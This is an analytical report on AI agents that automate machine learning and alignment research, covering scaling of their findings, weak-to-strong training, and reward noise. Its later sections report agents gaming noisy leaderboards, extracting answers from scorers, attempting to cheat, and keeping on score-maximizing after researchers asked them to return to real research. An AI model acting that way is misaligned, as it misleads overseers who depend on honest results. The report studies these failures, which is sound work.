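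Training could have been even shorter if judged by CORE score alone, but Karpathy stopped at 8.7 tokens per parameter to keep the validation loss below the old program's. The 11% saving therefore does not depend on a lucky CORE score. One weakness is that the repeated runs differed only through small hardware effects and all used the default order of the training data, which Karpathy calls one of the "unlucky" ones. Another order would have raised the old program's score, but it might not have raised the new program's by the same amount.

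VentureBeat reported that the roughly 20 improvements "transferred perfectly to larger models", but the leaderboard results show only their combined effect. An 11% saving in time could come from twenty changes that each save 0.6%, or from fifteen that each save 0.9% and five that each add 0.4%. With the simple keep-or-revert rule, an agent that tried 700 worthless changes would keep about six by luck, so a few of the 20 may well do nothing.

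Testing each change separately at 24 layers would take far too long. If the rise of 0.012 in the CORE score came equally from 20 changes, each would raise the score by about a ninth of its standard deviation, and detecting that would take about 1,200 runs of each version. Validation loss is less noisy, so it would need fewer runs. An agent could also remove the changes one at a time in the small model, as Prime Intellect's agents did in about 5% of their runs.

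At least one of autoresearch's gains failed to reproduce in a later session, according to that session's report. The gain came from warmup, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first 5% of training. The later session was an overnight run of the public version, in which the agent built on an earlier session's results and still lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte.

*‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the larger model as "still fairly small". Karpathy expects AI companies to have many agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". His own test covers one step up in scale, so it could easily miss scaling laws that cross at a much larger size.

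### Weak-to-strong training on Claude Sonnet 4

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) studied weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model well using only labels from a weaker one. This problem serves as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. On the main task, the student had to judge which of two chat replies was better.

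They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75. A student that scores below its teacher has a negative PGR.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, at a total cost of about $18,000. The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and so could use the test data to choose between methods. But the difference is so large that luck is unlikely to explain much of it.

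To test whether the methods depended on the chat data, the researchers applied two of them to judging mathematics and code. They could adjust the hyperparameters but not the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a news post about the study, reports that the best method's PGR was 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker for code.

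The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and a different set of chat comparisons. Their best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Anthropic's two accounts disagree about which method was tested on a production model. The technical post says it was one of the top-performing ideas, a method based on expectation maximization (EM) with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. The news post says it was the agents' most effective method, which would be the one with a PGR of 0.97. The technical post is more likely to be right, because it names the method and explains where it went wrong. If so, the study never tested its best method on a production model.

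The EM method starts by prompting the untrained student to choose the better reply, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. The strength of its preference gives a first estimate of the correct label. The method also estimates when the teacher tends to be wrong, and combines the evidence from the student and teacher into a probability for each label. It trains the student on these probabilities, then uses the improved student to re-estimate them.

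With Sonnet 4, the untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, and that the idea may be sound. They had asked the model to answer A or B immediately, without reasoning first.

This was a weak test of whether the method works in larger models. The model, the data and the training system all changed at once, and a result within the noise is compatible with a small real gain. Neither post gives the teacher's score or the ceiling for this test, so we can't convert the 0.5 points into a PGR and compare it with 0.78.

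Searching on small models may also have caused false rejects. Approaches that used reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed because the small models were not capable enough. Wen, Qiu and colleagues think these approaches might work on stronger models.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) was designed to include tests on new benchmarks and larger models. The researchers gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training). The models to be fixed had about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on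 one processor.

The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks per problem. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the safety gap that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which favors balanced improvement across benchmarks. Closing 80%, 80% and 5% of three gaps gives an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%. If a method leaves any one benchmark unimproved, its overall score is zero.

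The top-scoring method for each problem beat the untrained model in all ten cases on an additional held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. For each problem, the researchers then picked the leading method with the best score on this benchmark and used it to train a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The gains on the held-out benchmark persisted in all ten larger models.

The held-out benchmark had helped to choose the method, so its questions were no longer completely new. Petri, an automated auditing tool, is a cleaner test. One AI model invents scenarios to provoke the failure, and another rates the worst behavior from 1 to 10. The chosen methods outperformed the untrained models in almost every audit of the original models, and did at least as well in the larger ones.

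According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. These figures are probably too high because, as Chen and colleagues note, each winner is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases its score upward. The bias matters for the comparison with 28 human safety researchers, whose ideas all scored lower than the agents' best. The humans submitted only 30 ideas in total and could not revise them after seeing results.

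For two of the problems, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower in the ranking. Lower Petri scores are safer:

| Position in the agents' ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in the data a model reads. The middle method was about as safe as the winner on both problems. Higher benchmark scores near the top of the ranking may therefore reflect mostly luck or a better fit to the benchmarks. Four methods per problem are too few to rule out a slow but real improvement, and the researchers treat the question as open.

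When the agents optimized only one benchmark, their methods did not carry over to others. In one prompt-injection experiment, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark the agents were optimizing, but it closed only 2.0% on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. Three larger teams then worked on jailbreaks, each optimizing a different benchmark. All three made progress on their own benchmark, but their winning methods' average change on the tests they had not optimized was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

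The fixes may also have weakened the models' other abilities. The researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. But with only 200 to 300 questions per test, a score could drop by up to about 11 points without the change counting as significant. The instruction-following score fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five cases. Each drop could be noise, but if the results were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times. Some of the results share a baseline measurement, so the true probability is higher, but a real decline is still likely.

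The final experiment used a much stronger model, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten problems in it at once, testing more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model.

This shows that agents can find useful training data for a frontier model, but it doesn't test transfer from small models, because the agent ran its experiments on the Opus checkpoint. The agent was also optimizing the Petri score used in the comparison, so the 65% is probably a little too high. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could change the model's behavior.

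### What differed between the cases

| | Autoresearch | Weak-to-strong | Alignment failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model used in the search | 12 layers | 4 billion parameters | About 2 to 7 billion parameters |
| What the agents optimized | One validation loss | PGR on one chat task | Three to five benchmarks per problem |
| Larger model | 24 layers, same codebase | Claude Sonnet 4, with new data and a new training system | Models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large |
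| Result | 11% less training time | 0.5 points, within noise | Gains persisted for all ten problems |

The unsuccessful test changed the most things at once, and its method relied on a model ability that turned out to be weak in the new setting. In the alignment-failure study, agents optimized several benchmarks, and the study's own experiments suggest that this helps methods work on new benchmarks. But autoresearch optimized a single loss, and its changes still worked in the larger model.

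The tests also used different baselines. The August methods only had to beat a model with no additional training, whereas Karpathy's changes had to beat a program that people had already tuned for speed. A method can pass the first kind of test and still be worse than what a company already uses.

Three cases are too few to tell which of these differences mattered. A more informative experiment would apply the weak-to-strong method to progressively larger models from one family, with the same chat data throughout. If the gain shrank as the models grew, model size would be the likely explanation for the Sonnet 4 result; otherwise, the data or the training system would be more likely.

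Findings can also reverse with a small increase in model size if the task changes too. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that first improved an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters on CIFAR-10, then one with 22 million parameters on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten. Turning off Mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images, raised accuracy by 0.68 points on the first task, but turning it on raised accuracy by 0.77 points on the second.

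The agent had carried its old settings over to the new task and did not recheck them until a person told it to. The study recommends recording the model and dataset on which each finding was tested, and retesting the most important findings whenever either changes.

### Errors that do not average out

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that combining the results of many agent-run studies may not make up for any unreliability in the individual studies, because their errors are correlated. Copies of an AI model share the same weights and training data, the people who review their work share biases, and the studies often rely on the same methods and assumptions.

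Suppose that the error of each of n studies has standard deviation σ, and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each study's error has a standard deviation of σ and the errors are independent, averaging ten studies reduces the standard deviation to 0.32σ. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten studies reduces it only to 0.74σ, and adding more studies can't bring it below 0.71σ.

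Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each find evidence that a new model is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). To put numbers on this, suppose that a paper always clears an innocent model and clears a scheming one half the time. If we start with a 50% probability that the model is scheming, ten independent papers that clear it reduce this to 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that they would clear any model if it were false. The probability of scheming is then still about 9%, and more papers of the same kind would hardly lower it.

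Bowkis and colleagues worry most about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what test results imply about a more capable future model. They expect that agents trained to win human approval will mostly make errors that people don't notice. In many fields, later results expose such errors, but when the judgment is about a future model, the first sign of an error could be a dangerous model already in use.

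Chen and colleagues reply that their setting is safer because they use an objective benchmark, rather than a person's fallible judgment, to determine whether a fix works. They accept that their findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

The reply works for the narrow question of whether a method raised a benchmark score, but the correlation remains because a benchmark's flaws affect the results of everyone who relies on it. In the August study, versions of Claude also proposed the methods, checked the code, and served as Petri's auditor and judge. If the judge overlooked some kind of deception, it could overlook it in every audit, and running more audits would not reveal the problem. The jailbreak experiments show how this can happen on a small scale. The three teams scored 453 methods, but each team used only one benchmark, and more scoring on it would not have shown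 that the winner failed on the others.

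## What happens when a model is told or trained to maximize a noisy score?

Resubmitting an invalid proof to a proof checker never helps, but a worthless idea with a 5% chance of passing an experiment gets another chance with every new run. If the false accept rate is f and the tries are independent, the idea passes at least once in m tries with probability

1 − (1 − f)^m

This is 51% for 14 tries and 95% for 59. An agent told to raise a score can therefore succeed without improving anything, and a model trained on the verdicts can learn to do the same.

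Tries are independent only if something random changes between them, such as the seed. Running the same program through a fixed set of software tests usually produces the same result, so a model that fails has to submit a different program. Each new incorrect program might pass because the tests don't check for its particular error.

### Why more attempts stop helping

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied models that keep writing programs until one passes its tests. More attempts make it more likely that a program passes, but they can't raise the share of passing programs that are correct.

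Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts correct attempts with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. An attempt then passes with probability s = pt + (1 − p)f. If the model submits the first attempt that passes, the probability that it has submitted a correct one within N attempts is

(pt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves this formula and extends it to mixtures of models. The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so pt/s is a ceiling. For a proof checker f is zero and the ceiling is 100%, even if the checker often rejects valid proofs. For a research agent with 5% good ideas, a true accept rate of 80% and a false accept rate of 5%, the ceiling is 46%:

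| Ideas tried | Accepted a good idea | Accepted a useless idea | Accepted nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 5% | 91% |
| 10 | 27% | 33% | 40% |
| 30 | 43% | 51% | 6% |
| 100 | 46% | 54% | 0% |

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling on two sets of simple programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and much larger hidden test suites to check whether programs were actually correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were more often wrong. Some of these models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts.

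The researchers also subtracted a penalty for each wrong program submitted. When this penalty was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even though making more attempts carried no penalty.

Extra attempts can do harm because problems differ in difficulty. A model solves the easy ones within a few tries, so late passes come mostly from hard problems, on which correct answers are rare. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a passing answer is wrong is (1 − p)f/s, where p is the probability that an answer is correct, f is the false accept rate, and s is the probability that an answer passes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies this formula to mathematics problems. If the first pass comes on attempt 50, s is probably near 1/50, so with a false accept rate of 1%, about half of such answers are wrong. When human experts rechecked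 accepted answers, they found more false accepts on problems that had needed more attempts, and AI judges underestimated the error. By the same logic, an agent's change that is accepted after fifty failed variants deserves more suspicion than one that passed at once.

A verifier's error rate also depends on which model wrote the submission. Iyengar found that wrong programs by stronger models were more likely to pass the original HumanEval tests, with rates from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the result for weaker models, because weaker models submit more wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 3% of its wrong programs pass. Then 21% of its passing programs are wrong. For a strong model that is right 90% of the time, with 31% of its wrong programs passing, the figure is only 3%. Someone who measured a verifier's false accept rate on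 an older agent should measure it again for a newer one, whose mistakes may be harder to spot.

### When a second opinion helps

Checking each idea twice raises the ceiling a lot if the errors are independent. Suppose the research agent in the table accepts an idea only if it passes two runs with different seeds. The false accept rate falls from 5% to 0.25% and the true accept rate from 80% to 64%, so the ceiling rises from 46% to 93%. But a second run can't catch errors that both runs share, such as when an idea scores well only because it happens to fit the selection set.

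AI judges often share their mistakes. Iyengar examined eight judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of the answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The relative increase was larger for wrong answers, so the extra calls did not help. On difficult science questions, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the share of questions answered correctly by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the number of attempts.

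Many agents keep the highest score instead of the first acceptable one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that the outcome then depends on whether good or bad candidates produce more of the extremely high scores. Suppose half of an agent's ideas are good. Their scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while the bad ideas' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. An idea that scores 2 then has a 67% chance of being good, but an idea that scores 4 has only a 14% chance. Here, trying more ideas and keeping the highest-scoring one eventually makes the chosen idea less likely to be good. This could happen in machine learning research if bad changes tend to make training erratic.

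### What agents did when told to raise a score

Agents have exploited noise in this way without anyone suggesting it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues set no limit on submissions in Anthropic's April 2026 study of weak-to-strong training. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, picked the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. Some of the luck in the winning score is just a chance fit to the test examples, and training the next model on the winner's output could pass that fit on.

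Only very strict limits on submissions, such as about ten over hundreds of hours of work, suppressed the behavior. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully but did the same things. This may be partly because the winner's curse grows slowly with the number of submissions. Cutting 1,000 equally good submissions to 100 reduces the winner's expected luck by less than a quarter.

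Agents in this study also found shortcuts in the data and ways to extract the correct answers from the scoring system. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had predicted none of these exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others. The researchers recommend using entirely separate datasets to test what agents find.

Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team studies automated safety research, described three similar projects in August 2026. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked for up to about 16 hours and made a couple of hundred submissions. The system scored the submissions on hidden data and ranked them on a leaderboard.

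In one project, agents had to teach a model some made-up concepts. The best score climbed steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But one agent had decided that the hidden metric was "noise-dominated" and made more than ten near-duplicate submissions in a row to benefit from the noise. The team found this by copying an agent's conversation partway through the run and asking the copy about its goal. A plot of the best score so far couldn't have revealed it, because it rises even when every change is worthless.

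In another project, the agents had to collect evidence for a blog post, which an AI judge scored. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had all concluded that the judge's scores were noisy and had all begun resubmitting the same text until it got a new high score. The researchers asked them to return to real research, but the agents prioritized the original instruction to maximize the score. A second run with a different Claude model went much the same way. One agent in that run began gathering new data after restarting with an empty context, but when it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to trying to maximize the score.

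The third project went best, although its metric was useless. The agents had to plant a hidden behavior that would survive further training of the model, and their first attempts already reached the maximum score. Since they could not score any higher on the leaderboard, they designed harder tests of their own and used them to improve their methods. A repeat run had a similar outcome.

Because these are three different tasks, comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of noise. The blog post task also required agents to argue for a fixed conclusion, which the team thinks may have encouraged them to game the score. Still, resubmitting is a sensible way to follow those agents' instruction, because on a leaderboard that keeps the best score, submitting the same text again can raise its score but never lower it. Averaging all submissions of the same work would remove that advantage.

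Telling an agent what the score is for may not stop it from overfitting to that score. One person told Claude Fable that its true goal was to do well on a hidden test set and warned it not to overfit the validation set. Its last 13 submissions were still variations of one algorithm with different random seeds.

Outright cheating seems less common, at least where someone has looked for it. In the August 2026 study of ten alignment failures, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of agents' work, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. The company is cautiously optimistic that the search caught most attempts, because the agents' written reasoning still tends to reveal them, but it warns that this may not hold for future models. The rate could also be higher among winning methods, since there were about four attempts to cheat per problem on average, and a successful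 cheat is more likely than an honest method to rank first.

### Learning from yes-or-no verdicts

So far the models themselves have stayed the same. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes several attempts at each problem, and a verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the attempts that scored above the average for that problem.

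Let g be the share of attempts that are good, and let t and f again be the true and false accept rates. The average reward is gt + (1 − g)f. Compared with this average, a good attempt earns

t − [gt + (1 − g)f] = (1 − g)(t − f)

and a bad attempt earns

f − [gt + (1 − g)f] = −g(t − f)

Both are proportional to t − f. If training adjusts a single number, the log-odds of making a good attempt, each attempt moves it by its relative reward times 1 − g if the attempt was good and −g if it was bad. The average change is therefore proportional to

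g(1 − g)(t − f)

With a perfect verifier, t − f is 1. With a verifier that accepts at random, t − f is 0, and the model learns nothing on average. If t − f is negative, the model gets worse.

In the simplest research loop, a change with a true gain of one standard deviation passes 76% of the time, and a useless change passes 50% of the time. This gap of 26 percentage points makes the average signal 26% as strong as a perfect verifier's. The rewards vary about as much as they would with a perfect verifier, so averaging out their randomness takes roughly 15 times as many attempts (1/0.26²).

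*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition for GRPO, the standard algorithm for this kind of training. GRPO also divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which changes the speed of learning but not its direction. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and added random errors to the verdicts. As the theory predicts, accuracy on new problems improved when t − f was positive and declined when it was negative. They conclude that random errors affect how fast a model learns but not what it eventually learns.

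The delay can be long, though. In their equations, the share of bad attempts eventually falls as 1/time² with a perfect verifier, but only as 1/time if the verifier sometimes rejects good attempts. Late in training, cutting the bad share to a tenth therefore means multiplying the total training time by about ten, instead of about three with a perfect verifier.

Earlier experiments disagreed about how much random errors matter. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lv and colleagues (2025) could randomly flip up to 40% of training labels with little loss in performance. Cai and colleagues (2025) found larger losses, but could undo them with a correction that amounts to changing the learning rate. That would make sense if the noise had mainly slowed learning, so that models trained for a fixed time had not caught up.

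### When errors favor certain answers

The formula uses the same false accept rate for all bad attempts. If the verifier accepts one type of bad attempt more often than others, training makes that type more common, and the overall false accept rate rises as the model learns.

Suppose that 20% of a model's ideas are good and pass 80% of the time, and 79% are useless and pass 5% of the time. The other 1% are also useless, but have a feature that lets them pass 95% of the time. In each round, the model learns to produce ideas in the same proportions as those the verifier accepted:

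| Round | Good ideas | Ordinary useless ideas | Useless ideas with the feature | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 79% | 1% | 21% |
| 1 | 77% | 19% | 5% | 67% |
| 2 | 92% | 1% | 6% | 80% |
| 5 | 89% | 0% | 11% | 82% |
| 10 | 78% | 0% | 22% | 83% |
| 20 | 39% | 0% | 61% | 89% |
| 40 | 2% | 0% | 98% | 95% |

At the start, the overall false accept rate is 6% and t − f is 0.74. By the third round, nearly all of the remaining useless ideas have the feature, so the false accept rate is above 90% and t − f is negative. The share of accepted ideas rises throughout, so someone who watched only the reward would see steady progress.

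In research, the feature a model learns to exploit could be noise. Suppose a change passes if it beats the baseline's known average by two standard deviations in one run. A change that has no effect on the scores passes 2.3% of the time, but one that triples their standard deviation without improving their average passes 25% of the time. A model trained on these results would gradually learn to propose programs with erratic scores.

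Egashira and colleagues tested such errors on arithmetic problems with several decimal numbers, where they knew every correct answer and could plant errors in the verifier. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters:

| Planted error | What happened |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejecting correct answers in a certain format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
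| Accepting answers close to the correct one | Accuracy stopped improving at a lower level |
| Accepting any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stopped improving at a lower level |
| Accepting any answer containing "python" | Accuracy fell to almost zero |

A model can learn to avoid the format that the verifier wrongly rejects and then continue to improve. When the verifier accepted near misses, almost every answer was earning the full reward by about step 50, so the model had nothing left to learn from. The words "Certainly" and "python" had different effects because they encouraged different habits. The model could begin with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic, but to include "python" it wrote something that looked like code and then made up the output.

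The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Training could collapse even when the initial false accept rate was very low, and one pattern of errors caused a collapse while another with a higher error rate only limited accuracy. Egashira and colleagues also cite a 2025 mathematics study by Huang and colleagues, in which AI-based verifiers were more accurate than fixed rules at judging existing answers but produced worse models when used in training, because the models learned to exploit the verifiers.

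Planted errors may be easier to exploit than natural ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on programming problems whose tests had natural gaps. With training, the share of false accepts fell slightly in one of three model families and stayed flat in the other two, even when training continued for twice as long. But nearly half of the reward given to programs that the tests should have rejected went to programs with real bugs, and the bugs were concentrated on certain tasks.

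These findings probably differ because a trick like adding a word works on every problem, while exploiting a gap in one problem's tests rarely helps with another. Research agents may be closer to the first case, since all of their ideas are usually scored with the same metric on the same data. But this is a guess based on experiments in arithmetic and programming, where each problem has a definite answer and checking takes seconds. Research ideas have no definite answer, take longer to check, and get scores that vary from run to run.

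### Training models on research results

Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to propose research ideas. The automated system described earlier ran the ideas and returned their scores as rewards. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives details of what appears to be the same experiment. The model had 30 billion parameters and proposed ideas for improving a small model's mathematics and for training a small language model. Testing one batch of ideas took 256 graphics processors for the first task and 1,024 for the second.

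The average reward rose during training, but the best reward did not. The model therefore became more reliable without finding better ideas, and the best ideas matter most in research.

The design of the reward may explain much of this. The reward was accuracy on the mathematics task and 1 divided by the validation loss on the language task, and an idea whose code failed received 0. The language task's baseline loss of 3.255 gives a reward of 0.307. Lowering the loss by 0.05, a large gain for this task, would raise the reward only to 0.312. Going from failed code to working code increases the reward 64 times as much as that improvement, so the model learned mainly to propose ideas that run, and simple, safe ideas are the easiest to run. The noise between seeds, about 0.001 in the speedrun experiments described earlier, would matter far less here than the zero rewards for failed code.

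Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. They had GPT-5 generate 555 machine learning tasks and attempt each one up to 256 times. They kept 17,000 of about 34,000 records of these attempts, selecting mainly by score, and trained smaller models to imitate them. This resembles a single round in the table above, so errors in the scores have less chance to build up. But each record's score was the best of all its submissions, so the selection favored records with a lucky submission.

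On MLGym, a set of 13 research tasks, the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had combined scores 5.7%, 9.1% and 5.9% higher after training than before. Each figure comes from three evaluation runs, and only the smallest model's gain is significant by a t-test. When the researchers repeated the training with three seeds, the gains were 4.4% for the 8-billion model and 4.0% for the 14-billion model.

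Much of the improvement again came from finishing the task more often. The original 8-billion-parameter model produced a valid result in 21 of 39 runs, and the trained model did so in 38. The loss on the language-model training task fell only from 4.931 to 4.919.

Some of the scores are suspicious. On the CIFAR-10 image task, the trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter models each had two valid runs, and the reported averages imply that all four scored exactly 100%. Jordan's carefully trained classifiers averaged 94.4% on the same images. The agents' programs probably had some access to the correct answers, in which case the scoring falsely accepted their results. If similar records from GPT-5 passed the filter, the training taught the smaller models to repeat the mistake. The smallest model's gain doesn't depend on this, because it never produced a valid result on that task.

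The benefit of the filtering is also unclear. Training only on records that beat the baseline gave better results than training on unfiltered records in 9 of the 13 tasks and worse results in the other 4. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. Two of the nine wins were perfect scores on image tasks.

Shen and colleagues found no measurable benefit from stricter filtering when they trained the SERA coding agents. A larger model first changed some code, then tried to reproduce the change from a written description. The researchers measured the share of changed lines from the first version that reappeared in the second, and trained agents on records that met different thresholds for that share. With up to 7,400 records, requiring a complete match worked no better than requiring no match at all (p = 0.066).

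With three runs at each of four thresholds, the test could easily have missed a difference of 2 points. The thresholds also measured agreement between two attempts by the same model, not whether the code was correct. But the result is plausible when a model learns by imitation, because a record that ends in a wrong answer can still show how to find the relevant file, edit it and run the program. Shen and colleagues expect verification may become necessary once a model has learned these basic skills.
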